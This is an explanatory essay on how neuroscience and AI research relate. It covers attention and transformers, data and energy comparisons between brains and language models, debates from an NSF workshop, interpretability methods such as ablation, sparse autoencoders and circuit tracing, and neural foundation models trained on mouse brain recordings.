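The transformer, the design behind today's language models, came from work on machine translation. In 2014 Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio were working with recurrent networks that compressed a whole sentence into a fixed-length list of numbers before translating it. These networks translated long sentences poorly, so the researchers let the network use all the original words while translating and give more weight to the relevant ones, a mechanism now known as attention. In 2017 Ashish Vaswani and seven colleagues, most of them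 at Google, removed the recurrence and kept attention. Recurrent networks must process words in order, whereas attention can process all the words of a training sentence at once, which suits chips that do many calculations in parallel.

To update its representation of one word, a transformer gives every word in view a score s for relevance and converts the scores into weights:

weight of word j = e^(sⱼ) / (e^(s₁) + e^(s₂) + …)

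In "The cat slept because it was tired", suppose the scores for "it" are 2 for "cat", 1 for "tired" and 0 for "slept", ignoring the other words. The weights are then 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The network mixes information from the three words in those proportions, so its new representation of "it" comes mostly from "cat". Training by backpropagation determines how the network calculates the scores.

In an October 2026 paper, Fellous and colleagues nevertheless list attention among the ideas AI took from neuroscience. They write that it draws on a principle of the cortex, which must direct limited resources to the inputs that matter, and cite a 1985 study of selective attention. The resemblance is loose. Bahdanau and colleagues presented their mechanism as a way to remove a bottleneck in translation, and the standard transformer scores every word, so it doesn't save computation by ignoring irrelevant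 ones.

Ganguli mentions a closer link: the transformer is mathematically related to a modified Hopfield network. Researchers described this relationship in 2020, three years after engineers built the transformer, so it cannot explain where the design came from. It better supports the idea that some theory applies to both memory networks and language models.

Transformers have since made several predictions about what AI would need from biology outdated. In the Quanta Magazine article that quoted Matthew Cobb, the neuroscientist Srikanth Ramaswamy said that artificial networks had "no way to reason" as a brain does, and that biological detail could play a huge role in changing this. At a workshop held by the US National Science Foundation (NSF) in August 2025, Terrence Sejnowski said language models had only "rudimentary reasoning abilities". Within about a year, AI systems were settling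 famous open problems in mathematics. Engineers achieved this mainly with larger models, more training by reward, and search. Training by reward has roots in animal psychology, but AI researchers borrowed the idea decades ago.

### How much networks leave out

AI has progressed while leaving out most of what neuroscientists study. According to Quanta Magazine, a deep network needs five to eight layers to match the complexity of a single biological neuron. Brains also use neuromodulators, chemicals that spread across whole regions and change how circuits behave over seconds to minutes. The branch from which a neuron releases these molecules can also matter, and can influence whether a mouse keeps running. Mac Shine, a neurobiologist at the University of Sydney, said nobody would know "where to put that in a neural network".

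Ramaswamy's team has tried adding some of this variety to artificial networks. In preliminary work from 2024, networks learned better when their units fired at different rates. He warns that too much biological detail would require a great deal of computing power, so researchers need to find out which details are useful.

Neuroscientists also tend to be more interested in AI than AI researchers are in neuroscience. Quanta Magazine reports that the brain is "not top of mind" for most computer scientists, while many neuroscientists think about AI a great deal. In their January 2026 report on the NSF workshop, Fellous and colleagues wrote more bluntly that most AI researchers "do not care about neuroscience". This was the participants' impression, not a survey result.

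David Sussillo, a computational neuroscientist, worked in both fields as they separated. He spent almost two decades at Google Brain and Meta Reality Labs while holding an academic appointment at Stanford. The Transmitter introduced its October 2026 interview with him as an account of the fields' "divergent paths" and where they might still meet. The caption suggests that AI may help neuroscience in the short term, and that neuroscience may still offer insights useful to AI research in the long term.

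### The case that AI still needs neuroscience

In *Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence* (2017), Demis Hassabis and three colleagues wrote that neuroscience could help AI by suggesting new algorithms and by showing that an existing algorithm was worth pursuing because the brain used something similar. One of their examples was DeepMind's program for playing Atari video games, which stored its experiences and replayed them during training. The hippocampus also seems to replay recent experiences, especially during rest and sleep. But the computer scientist Long-Ji Lin had used replay in 1992 to get more learning out of limited experience, so the origin of the idea is less clear than the example suggests.

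A second example concerned forgetting. A network that learns one task and then another tends to overwrite what it knew. Some evidence suggests that brains protect the synapses that matter for an old skill by making them harder to change. DeepMind researchers imitated this by adding a penalty to the training error:

total error = error on the new task + importance × (w − old w)²

Suppose a weight w is 1 after the first task, and the error on the new task is (w − 3)². If the weight had no importance for the first task, it moves to 3. If its importance is 9, the total error is lowest at 1.2, so the weight barely moves and the network keeps more of its old skill.

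Hassabis and colleagues, who made the best-known case for learning from the brain, treated biological plausibility as a guide rather than a requirement, because what matters in engineering is whether something works.

Five years later, in *Toward Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence*, Zador, Richards and colleagues (2022) made a broader appeal for investment in basic NeuroAI research and proposed the embodied Turing test. The paper appeared in a journal in 2023. Its 27 authors included Ganguli and Sussillo, as well as Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, two of the engineers most responsible for deep learning. Some leading AI researchers evidently care about neuroscience, whatever most of their colleagues think.

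The NSF workshop brought together about seventy researchers and programme managers. In their October 2026 paper, Fellous and colleagues used the workshop's discussions to identify three gaps in current AI. It struggles with the physical world, and although it can pass a bar exam, it cannot clear a table and wash the dishes. Most systems stop learning once training ends, while a doctor improves with every patient. AI also uses too much energy and data.

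For each gap they suggest principles from biology. One example is the reflex that keeps a person's gaze steady when the head turns. It acts in about 10 milliseconds, too fast to involve the cortex. If new glasses make the reflex inaccurate, the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain, detects the slipping image and corrects the reflex over hours or days. A faster circuit then adopts the new setting. A robot could also use a slow system to learn and a fast one to act.

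The gaps are real, but they do not show that engineers must study brains to close them. An animal's abilities prove that a problem has a solution, and engineers may find a different one. Fellous and colleagues acknowledge that scaling up current methods may well keep producing gains. They also mention robots that walk over natural terrain and drones that race at champion level, both of which rely on machine learning rather than detailed models of a brain. Their main forecast, that the field will need new designs whether the current approach stalls in three years or fifteen, is hard to test soon.

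### Disagreement at the workshop

The January 2026 report by Fellous and colleagues includes personal statements from participants, some of whom disagree with its overall message. Tobi Delbruck of ETH Zurich, who has spent decades building brain-inspired sensors and chips, wrote that "slavishly imitating the brain was holding us back", because ordinary digital chips kept improving and were easier to design and manufacture. He still expects some brain-inspired methods to spread, especially ways of skipping unnecessary calculations in phones and robots.

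Colin Bredenberg, a researcher in Montreal, worried that AI could harm neuroscience. AI companies' money draws researchers towards language, vision and robotics and away from topics such as smell or the chemistry of synapses. He warned that neuroscientists might import "inappropriate tools" that engineers had developed for large computers and commercial purposes, without enough regard for how biology differs. If they do, the two fields could become more alike while neuroscience gets worse.

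Michael Stryker, a neurobiologist at the University of California, San Francisco, argued that real AI would need a model of the world that includes lasting objects, time, space and causes. But neurobiologists, he added, are "still clueless" about how the human brain produces one, so an engineer who shared his goal would have no design to copy.

Christopher Kanan of the University of Rochester distinguishes AI that automates work from humanlike AI. He expects the first to develop without a humanlike mind, but thinks the second would need to learn continually, simulate outcomes internally and have some kind of body. On this view, neuroscience matters much more to humanlike AI. Kanan predicts that the first humanlike systems will appear by the mid-2030s and will not be language models.

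Blake Richards argued the other side most strongly. He wrote that brains and AI systems must both solve the problems of credit assignment, control and representation, just as birds and aircraft must both deal with lift. He regards NeuroAI as having fulfilled an old hope for a general science of intelligence. But his comparison with flight fits a shared core theory better than a full merger of the two fields.

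### The gap in data

Ganguli's case for learning from the brain rests largely on the brain's efficiency. He estimates that a large language model trains on about ten trillion words, 100,000 times the hundred million or so that a person encounters. He adds that a person would need 240,000 years to read the model's training data, which is about right at 240 words a minute for eight hours a day.

The word counts leave out much on both sides. Children see, hear and handle things in addition to listening to speech. Ganguli doubts that this explains the whole difference, because it is unclear how watching more scenes would enable people to invent general relativity. Children who are blind from birth also learn to speak, so sight cannot be essential to learning language.

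Evolution gives a child a head start too. The human genome has about three billion letters of up to two bits each, so it holds at most about 750 megabytes. That is far too little to specify a hundred trillion synapses individually. In their October paper, Fellous and colleagues describe the genome as a compact set of rules for building a brain, refined by countless trials over evolution. Nobody knows how much experience it took to find those rules.

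A language model can also answer questions about law, chemistry and programming in dozens of languages, which no person can do after hearing a hundred million words. For a fairer comparison, Alex Warstadt and colleagues ran the BabyLM Challenge (2023), a contest for networks trained on at most 100 million words, roughly as many as a child hears. On the contest's tests, which focused on language, the winning entries beat some models trained on trillions of words. The data gap for basic grammar is therefore much smaller than 100,000 to 1, although a wide gap probably remains for broad knowledge and reasoning.

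### The gap in energy

Ganguli compares the brain's 20 watts with the tens of megawatts that training a language model can consume, and describes the gap as about a factor of a million. That ratio is correct for 20 megawatts, but watts measure the rate of energy use. A training run lasts for months and a person takes years to grow up, so a comparison of the energy used for learning must multiply each rate by its duration.

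| Learner | Power | Time | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain, from birth to age 20 | 20 watts | 20 years | 3.5 megawatt-hours |
| Example of a training run | 20 megawatts | 90 days | 43,200 megawatt-hours |

The training run uses about 12,000 times as much energy as the brain. In their October paper, Fellous and colleagues put the energy for training a leading model at about 50 gigawatt-hours, which gives a similar ratio of about 14,000.

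Even this comparison depends on what one counts. A brain cannot learn without a body, and a whole person uses roughly 100 watts, which reduces the gap in the table to a factor of about 2,500. Engineers can also copy a trained model, whereas every child has to learn from the beginning. If a hundred million people used a model that took 50 gigawatt-hours to train, each person's share would be half a kilowatt-hour, the energy a brain uses in 25 hours. Running the model would take additional energy. Quanta Magazine points out that it is also unclear whether the brain's training should include hundreds of millions of years of evolution. Leo Kozachkov, a computational neuroscientist, told the magazine that researchers still debate the right comparison.

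The brain is still very energy-efficient, and researchers partly understand why. Ordinary computers keep memory and processors apart, and moving data between them takes far more energy than the arithmetic. Synapses store information where the brain uses it, and only a small fraction of neurons fire at any moment. Ganguli adds that digital chips use extra energy to make every step fast and reliable, while brains work with steps that are slow and often fail.

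Engineers have built chips on these principles, but memory is an obstacle. Fellous and colleagues note in their January report that the cheapest high-capacity memory works best when a program reads it in a predictable order, and spikes arrive unpredictably. Updating a network layer by layer, which is less like a brain, may therefore remain the better compromise. Efficiency is probably the strongest practical reason for engineers to study brains, but the design that works best in living cells may not suit silicon best.

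### Is discovery still uniquely human?

In the same essay, Ganguli points out that people went from Newton's physics to Einstein's in only ten generations. He writes that this ability to generalise far beyond past experience "remains uniquely human". AI's mathematical results of 2026 make that claim hard to maintain.

In May an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians checked the proof, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (2026). By July the AI model Fable had helped find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing problem in algebra. The mathematician Terence Tao, in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), noted that the counterexample was very quick to verify but highly unlikely to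 turn up in a brute-force search. In November the Riemann hypothesis was proved with the help of AI.

Ganguli's essay describes a method that could produce such results. A language model guesses the next step of a proof, a separate program checks it, and the model tries again if the step is wrong. This kind of guessing and checking can include work as difficult as OpenAI's on multiplying large grids of numbers (matrices). Andreas Maier's *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026) explains that the number of steps grows as n^2.25 for an n-by-n matrix, rather than n² as many researchers had expected. To prove that no faster method exists, the AI had to find an argument that covers every possible method, including those nobody has thought of.

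A narrower version of Ganguli's claim may still be true. People had already posed these problems, and mathematics has an agreed way of checking the answers, whereas Einstein had to decide which assumptions about space and time to give up, with few measurements to guide him. The AI systems had also learned from far more text than any mathematician could read, so Ganguli's point about efficiency still holds, even though machines can now make new discoveries too.

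### The argument that humanlike AI is intractable

Some critics object to the whole project of building a mind by training a network. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), Iris van Rooij, Olivia Guest and four colleagues argue that no feasible amount of computation could produce humanlike cognition by learning from data. They imagine an engineer who can use any learning method and has an unlimited supply of perfect examples of how people behave in different situations. The engineer must find a program, below a certain size, that matches human behavior at least slightly better than chance.

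The engineer cannot try every possible program, because there are about 10⁹⁰ programs just 300 binary digits long, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Van Rooij and colleagues prove that a fast method guaranteed to find a suitable program could also solve a large class of problems known as NP-hard. Nearly all computer scientists believe no fast general method exists for those problems.

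The proof is consistent with human thought being an efficient computation, because running a program can be easy even when finding it is hard. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that existing AI systems are at best "decoys" that distort our picture of the mind. They want researchers to use AI instead as a theoretical tool, writing models, simulations and proofs that make theories of cognition precise enough to test.

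The computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy replied in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable* (2024) that the proof makes an unjustified assumption about the data. The proof treats human behaviour as able to follow almost any pattern, but real behaviour has a particular structure that may suit a particular learning method. Many NP-hard problems are manageable in practice for the same reason. Finding the shortest route through a set of cities is NP-hard in general, yet software has solved the problem exactly for thousands of cities.

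Language models support Guerzhoy's reply. They learn from examples of what people wrote and predict the next word far better than chance, so human writing, at least, is not one of the impossible cases. The theorem may be mathematically correct but have little bearing on what engineers can build. But the advice to use AI as a theoretical tool does not depend on the theorem, and it fits the earlier finding that good predictions do not establish a shared mechanism.

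### Do brains compute?

A different objection is that brains do not compute at all. If so, "learning and computation", the supposed common ground of the two fields, would describe only one of them. Neuroscientists still argue about this, as two podcasts from The Transmitter in late 2026 show. In *Should neuroscience shift from a computational mind to a navigating one?*, Andrea Hiott proposes understanding the mind through navigation. In *Brains aren't computational machines, so what are they?*, the neuroscientists Luiz Pessoa and Xaq Pitkow and the philosopher Luis Favela debate whether to use the word "computation" for brain activity at all.

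In 1995 the philosopher Tim van Gelder suggested that brains might be less like a computer than like James Watt's governor, which keeps a steam engine at a steady speed. A computer could do the governor's job by measuring the speed, comparing it with a target, calculating a correction and adjusting the steam valve. Watt's governor has two weighted arms on a spinning shaft. When the engine speeds up, the arms swing outwards and partly close the valve, which slows the engine and lets the arms fall. The arms and the engine continuously affect each other, and the device never calculates anything in steps.

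One reply is that the angle of the arms varies with the engine's speed and controls the valve, so it does represent the speed. Another is that computation need not involve separate steps. Ganguli's example is addition, which takes a circuit of many transistors on a digital chip, while a neuron adds its inputs directly because voltages combine according to the laws of electromagnetism. Whether that counts as computing depends partly on the definition, and a neuroscientist can use the same equations for the neuron either way.

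Giving up the word would not rule out a shared science. Recurrent networks are also systems whose parts affect one another over time, and engineers' mathematical theory of control applies to governors, robots and reflexes. In a workshop statement published by Fellous and colleagues, the neuroscientist Joe Paton argued that intelligence evolved to control behaviour in a changing world. A science built on control could include both brains and machines, although it would be more relevant to robots than to language models.

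Alexander Ororbia, a computer scientist at the Rochester Institute of Technology, takes a position that would be more damaging to unification. In his workshop statement, he suggested that future AI might follow "mortal computation", the view that a system's calculations are inseparable from the material that carries them out. Marr compared a cash register with a child holding a pencil because he thought both could run the same procedure. If Ororbia's view is right about brains, a program on an ordinary chip could share a brain's goal but not its procedure, and a full merger would require different machines as well as better theories.

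## From 2020: the methods of neuroscience applied to AI systems

Engineers can build AI systems without studying brains, but they often cannot explain how the systems work, because training sets the weights and nobody plans them individually. Interpretability researchers therefore study trained networks much as neuroscientists study brains. They record from units, disable some, stimulate others and look for the parts that handle a particular task. Two researchers had already tried several of these methods on a machine whose workings they knew, and the results gave reason to doubt that such methods could explain a complex machine.

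### A test on a microprocessor

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied standard analyses from neuroscience to a simulation of the MOS 6502, the processor in early home computers such as the Apple I. Other engineers had photographed the chip and worked out every connection, and the simulation tracked all 3,510 of its transistors. Jonas and Kording had the simulated chip start up three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, and treated these as three behaviours of one animal. They counted each time a transistor switched on as a spike.

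| Analysis | Finding | Why it did not explain the chip |
|---|---|---|
| Wiring diagram | Several apparent types of transistor | The chip has only one physical type |
| Lesions | Some transistors were necessary for only one game | They do general jobs, such as adding |
| Tuning curves | Some transistors were most active at a certain screen brightness | They did not directly control brightness |
| Correlations | Weak between pairs, strong across the group | Very simple interactions produced the same pattern as in brains |
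| Average activity of regions | Rhythms like those in brain recordings | The rhythms were by-products of the computation |
| Predicting one region's activity from another's | Some real influences between regions | It missed others and suggested some that do not exist |
| Reducing all activity to six patterns | Some patterns followed the chip's clock and its read-write signal | This says little about how the chip processes information |

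An engineer would instead explain that the chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, sends numbers from temporary stores to an arithmetic unit, and moves on to the next instruction. The arithmetic unit contains adders, which are made of logic gates, which are made of transistors. None of the analyses revealed this hierarchy.

The lesions show how such a method can mislead. Jonas and Kording disabled each transistor in turn and checked whether each of three games still drew its first picture. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and disabling any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Another 186 were each necessary for just one game, but this doesn't show that the chip contains "Donkey Kong transistors". A transistor might help the chip to subtract, and Donkey Kong might be the only game that subtracts anything before its first picture. Disabling that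 transistor would then stop only Donkey Kong, although subtraction isn't specific to that game.

Jonas and Kording's results show that tuning curves, rhythms and selective lesion effects can all appear in a system without explaining how it works. The results do not prove that the same analyses fail on brains, because brains differ greatly from processors, as Jonas and Kording accept. More data would not have helped, since the simulation already supplied as much as they wanted. They recommended experiments that isolate a single computation, and better theories of what to look for. For example, someone who knew that processors contain adders could search for one.

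### Recording, lesions and stimulation

Hubel and Wiesel found out what a cell in a cat's brain responds to by showing the cat many patterns. Similarly, interpretability researchers feed a network large amounts of text or many pictures and note which inputs activate a unit. The results are often confusing. *Decomposing language models into understandable components*, a summary of work at Anthropic, the AI company that makes the Claude models, describes one neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

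In ablation, the counterpart of a brain lesion, researchers disable part of a network and see what it can no longer do. The simplest way is to set a neuron's activity to zero, but Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, warn that zero may be an abnormal value. Suppose a neuron's activity is always about 4 for a singular subject and 6 for a plural one. Later layers have never received a 0 from it, so the model may fail for that reason alone. In activation patching, researchers instead replace the 4 with the 6 from a similar sentence with a plural subject and check whether the model now writes "are" rather than "is".

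Neuroscientists stimulate cells with electric current or, in genetically altered animals, with light. In a network, researchers can push the activity of a whole layer in a chosen direction, which they call steering:

new activity = old activity + strength × direction

If two neurons have activities of 2 and 1, steering along the direction (0.6, 0.8) with a strength of 5 adds 3 and 4, so both become 5. Steering can target an exact combination of neurons anywhere in the layer, unlike an electrode, which stimulates whichever cells lie near its tip.

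### Looking for a language network

Neuroscientists often locate a function in the brain by comparing responses to two kinds of stimulus. To find the language areas, they scan people while they read sentences and lists of made-up words, and look for places that respond more to the sentences. In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) gave language models the same test, with 240 sentences and 240 strings of non-words. They labelled the 1 per cent of units most selective for sentences over non-words as each model's language network.

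They then ablated those units. Mistral-7B, which normally continued "The quick brown fox" with "jumps over the lazy dog", now repeated the word "fool". Ablating the same number of random units left the sentence intact. Across ten models, ablating 0.125 per cent of units chosen this way clearly reduced scores on language tests. The same approach worked less well for other abilities. Only three of the ten models had specialised units for reasoning, and four had them for understanding other people's thoughts.

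The size of the lesion matters too, because a large enough lesion harms a model almost regardless of which units it removes. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025), ablating the 0.5 per cent of units most involved in grammar reduced performance by 5.3 per cent, compared with 1 per cent for random units. When 5 per cent of units were ablated, performance fell by 15.2 per cent for the grammar units and 12.7 per cent for random ones.

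Hanna and colleagues looked for circuits, the smallest parts of a model that can still do a task when everything else is disabled, because units can be necessary for a task without being enough to do it. They compared circuits for ten tasks in five models. Circuits for grammar and word meaning overlapped little with circuits for reasoning and factual knowledge, as in the brain, but they also overlapped little with one another. The grammar and word-meaning circuits did better at one another's tasks than at reasoning tasks, which suggests some shared mechanism but not a single language network.

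A larger study found clearer divisions. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, gave six models 46 tasks in language, formal reasoning, social reasoning and physical reasoning. In people, each of these domains relies mainly on a different brain network. For each task, they paired problems that differed in one detail, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16, and scored every neuron:

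score = (activity on first problem − activity on second problem) × effect of the neuron on the answer

A neuron with activities of 3 and 1 and an effect of 0.2 would score 0.4. The researchers then compared the top 0.1 per cent of neurons for every pair of tasks. The average overlap was 12.9 per cent for tasks in the same domain and 3 per cent for tasks in different domains. Disabling the top neurons for one task reduced accuracy by an average of 25.9 percentage points on other tasks in the same domain and 2.5 points on tasks in other domains.

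Han and colleagues suggest that specialisation may be a general property of intelligent systems, and compare it to wings, which evolved separately in birds and bats. Their results weaken an older explanation that brains specialise to save energy, because training does not penalise a language model for using more neurons. But the comparison with wings is imperfect, since language models learn from text that people wrote. The researchers also assigned many tasks to a brain network without direct evidence from people doing those tasks.

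Another 2026 study, *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, shows how much such findings can depend on the method. It describes a search for neurons that handle English or Chinese in 17 models. Ablating the Chinese-selective neurons hurt the models' Chinese more than their English in every case, but ablating the English-selective neurons reliably hurt English more in only five models. Which language's neurons the researchers could locate, and how cleanly, also depended on how they measured a neuron's importance.

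### Sparse coding, from the cortex to language models

A neuron that responds to both citations and Korean may simply be the wrong unit to study. The most widely used alternative comes from a theory of the visual cortex. Olshausen and Field (1996), in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, wanted to explain why simple cells respond to edges at one angle and place. They investigated the idea that the cortex describes each scene with as few active cells as possible. Their model builds a patch of an image from basic patterns:

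image ≈ a₁φ₁ + a₂φ₂ + …

The φ's are the patterns, and each a is the strength of one pattern in the image. Leaving out a scaling constant, learning minimises this cost:

cost = Σ(image − reconstruction)² + λΣS(aᵢ)

The first sum adds up the errors over all the pixels. S is a penalty on activity, such as the absolute value of a, and λ sets how much sparseness matters compared with accuracy.

Olshausen and Field trained 192 initially random patterns on patches of 16 by 16 pixels from ten photographs of natural scenery. After about 400,000 patches, most of the patterns had become small edges or stripes at a particular angle, place and scale, much like those that simple cells respond to most strongly. The researchers had not built edges into the model. The model did not explain why some simple cells respond to only one direction of movement, or how later visual areas work.

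A sparse autoencoder applies nearly the same idea to a language model. Researchers record the activity x of one layer while the model processes text, and train a second, small network to rebuild that activity from a few features. In the version of Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, the calculation is:

c = ReLU(Mx + b)

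reconstruction = Mᵀc

cost = |x − reconstruction|² + α(c₁ + c₂ + …)

Each row of the matrix M is the direction of one feature, and c holds the features' strengths. ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, b is an adjustable offset, and α sets the penalty for feature activity. Mᵀ is M with its rows and columns swapped, so the network uses the same directions to detect features and to rebuild the activity.

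Suppose the layer has two neurons, with activities of 3 and 4, and the autoencoder has three features with directions A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (0.6, 0.8). It could rebuild the activity exactly as 3A + 4B or as 5C. If α is 0.1, the penalty is 0.7 for the first and 0.5 for the second, so training favours the single feature C. The penalty also introduces a small bias, because a strength of 4.95 gives a slightly lower total loss than the correct value of 5.

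The autoencoder computes the strengths in one step, whereas Olshausen and Field's model searched for the best combination for each image. In the example, Mx gives 3 for A, 4 for B and 5 for C. Setting A and B to zero takes offsets of −3 and −4. But the −3 offset would also set A to zero when A is the only feature present, at a strength of 3. The faster method can therefore miss features that a full search would find.

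Anthropic's 2023 paper *Towards monosemanticity* describes splitting a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features. Cunningham and colleagues found a feature that was active mainly on apostrophes. Removing it made the model less likely to write "s" next, as expected. Many features are harder to interpret. Cunningham and colleagues had GPT-4 describe each feature, then tested how well a language model could predict the feature's activity from the description. The first five features in one layer scored between −0.11 and 0.57, where 1 is a perfect correlation. On average the features still scored better than individual neurons, although the advantage shrank in later layers.

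A more basic problem is that a good score on common tests does not show that an autoencoder has found the model's own features. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes autoencoders that scored close to fully trained ones on several of these tests, even though their feature directions had barely moved from their random starting points. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) adds that an autoencoder can work well without finding reproducible features.

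The mathematics also has a different role in each field. In Olshausen and Field's equation, each a stood for the activity of a real cell, so the equation was a theory of what the cortex does. An autoencoder's features belong to a second network that the researchers built, and the language model may not use them. Both approaches assume that a scene or sentence contains only a few of the many things it could contain. This assumption is about the world, so it could be part of a theory that covers both brains and machines.

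### Mixed selectivity and superposition

AI researchers call a neuron that responds to several unrelated things polysemantic. Neuroscientists usually call the same behaviour mixed selectivity, as *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) points out. But the two fields' main theories of why it happens are quite different.

In AI, the leading explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. A single neuron can store two features if one pushes its activity up and the other pushes it down:

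h = f₁ − f₂

Here f₁ and f₂ are 1 when their features are present and 0 otherwise. If h is 1, the first feature is present, and if h is −1, the second is. The method fails only when both are present, because h is then 0, the same value as when neither is present. If each feature independently appears in one sentence in 100, both appear in one in 10,000. Rare features can therefore share a neuron with few errors.

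Neuroscientists have mostly emphasised a different benefit. Suppose a monkey must press a button when exactly one of two lights is on. If each neuron follows only one light, no weighted sum of their activity gives the right answer, for the same reason that a perceptron cannot compute exclusive-or. A third neuron n that fires only when both lights are on solves the problem:

response = light 1 + light 2 − 2n

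The response is 1 when only one light is on, and 0 when both or neither are. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) cites theoretical work showing that this kind of mixing makes groups of neurons more flexible.

Superposition fits many features into few dimensions, whereas this sort of mixed selectivity adds dimensions that later cells can use. Recording from one neuron cannot distinguish the two. Shi and colleagues describe a third case, where features have separate directions that do not line up with single neurons. With two neurons, for example, features along (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6) do not interfere, but both neurons respond to both features.

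In *From superposition to sparse codes*, Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) propose a single framework for brains and artificial networks. They showed a vision network pictures of an elephant, a pink ball, and the two together. The sum of its activity for the first two pictures was close to its activity for the third. This supports superposition in that network, but showing the same for a brain would require brain recordings.

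### Tracing the steps behind an answer

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku reaches its answers. They trained a replacement with 30 million features for part of the model and mapped which features activated which others. They compared this map to a neuroscientist's wiring diagram.

For one prompt, the model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. The map suggested that features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". The model used a shortcut alongside these two steps. The researchers checked the map by intervening in the original model. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with California features, it answered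 "Sacramento".

In another case, the model had to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" became active at the line break, before the model began the second line. The researchers could change the likely final word by suppressing these features and activating one for "green", but only at the line break. They found such planning features in about half of the poems they examined.

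These experiments are more informative than the lesions to the microprocessor. The researchers isolated one computation, labelled the features before intervening, and could predict the specific new answer that the intervention would produce. They could not make such a prediction from knowing only that a transistor is necessary for Donkey Kong.

The method has serious limits. Lindsey and colleagues say it gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published examples are successes. Even those examples cover only a small fraction of the mechanisms. The replacement model reproduces the original imperfectly, so the maps include "error nodes" for activity that nobody can interpret. It also copies the original model's attention patterns without explaining them, so it cannot show why the model moved information from one word to another.

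### The difference in experimental access

Researchers with access to a network can read every weight, record every neuron at once, disable or stimulate any of them, and try any input. They can also restore the network and repeat the experiment exactly. Han and colleagues tested 2,070 combinations of lesion and task in each of six models, or 12,420 in all. Outsiders can run such experiments only on models whose weights are public, as these six were.

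Neuroscientists cannot do any of this with a human brain. Hanna and colleagues point out that causal evidence in people comes mainly from accidental brain damage or from magnetic stimulation, which affects large areas. Experimenters can control individual neurons more precisely in animals, but they cannot read the strength of every synapse. An animal also learns and gets tired, so a repeated experiment never involves exactly the same brain.

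This makes networks a good place to test methods before using them on brains. If a method for locating functions gives misleading results in a network, where researchers can check every neuron, neuroscientists have reason to distrust it in a brain scan. A method that works in a network may still fail on brains, because brain recordings are noisy and incomplete. Researchers can also have complete access to a system and still not understand it, as the microprocessor study showed.

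Shared methods alone do not make neuroscience and AI research one science. The case for one science would be stronger if findings about artificial neural networks correctly predicted new findings about brains. Han and colleagues propose a test of this kind, in which a language model predicts which brain network a new task will engage and neuroscientists then scan people doing the task. The results would be strong evidence only if the model's predictions were more accurate than those neuroscientists could make from a description of the task alone.

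## From 2023: AI models trained on brain recordings

While interpretability researchers were applying the methods of neuroscience to AI, neuroscientists borrowed the approach behind chatbots, which is to train a large network on as much data as possible and then adapt it to particular uses. Their versions, called neural foundation models, are trained on recordings from many brains and then adapted to new animals, people or tasks. Two early examples, POYO and Neural Data Transformer 2, appeared in 2023. Both learn patterns of spikes that carry over from one animal or recording session to another, according to the review *Dissecting neuronal circuit function and dysfunction in Alzheimer’s disease mouse models*. In November 2026, The Transmitter reported that several teams were investing tens of millions of dollars in the approach. Meta, Stanford University and Neuralink had all released or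 started building such models that year.

The networks that predicted activity in monkeys' visual cortex in the 2010s were first trained to recognise objects, and researchers fitted only a final set of weights to the neural recordings. In a simulation built from a connectome, each simulated cell stands for a real one. Training a neural foundation model adjusts the network until its outputs match brain recordings, so the model doesn't need a separate task or a connectome. Its outputs correspond to real neurons or brain areas, but the rest of the network need not resemble the circuits that connect them.

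### A shared core for many mice

Wang, Fahey and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*, recorded from about 135,000 neurons in the visual cortex of 14 mice while the animals watched videos. Most of the network they trained on these recordings is a core that turns the video into 512 visual features. Two smaller parts give the core information about the animal. One uses eye position to work out what the mouse could see of the screen, and the other uses running and pupil size as signs of the mouse's state. A readout then predicts each neuron's activity as a weighted sum of the features at one location in the scene, with separate weights for each neuron, as in a brain score.

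The core's real features are rarely easy to name, but suppose it had only two, rightward movement at 0.8 and a vertical edge at 0.2. If a neuron in one mouse had weights of 10 and 5 for these features, its predicted activity would be 10 × 0.8 + 5 × 0.2 = 9. If a neuron in another mouse had weights of 0 and 20, its predicted activity would be 0 × 0.8 + 20 × 0.2 = 4. The core is the same for both mice.

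Wang and colleagues first trained the network on more than 900 minutes of recordings from eight mice, with about 66,000 neurons. They then froze the core and fitted only the other parts to four new mice. For comparison, they trained the same design from scratch on each new mouse. The models trained from scratch needed more than an hour of data from each mouse to reach an accuracy of 65% of the noise ceiling on unfamiliar videos, while those with the shared core needed less than half an hour.

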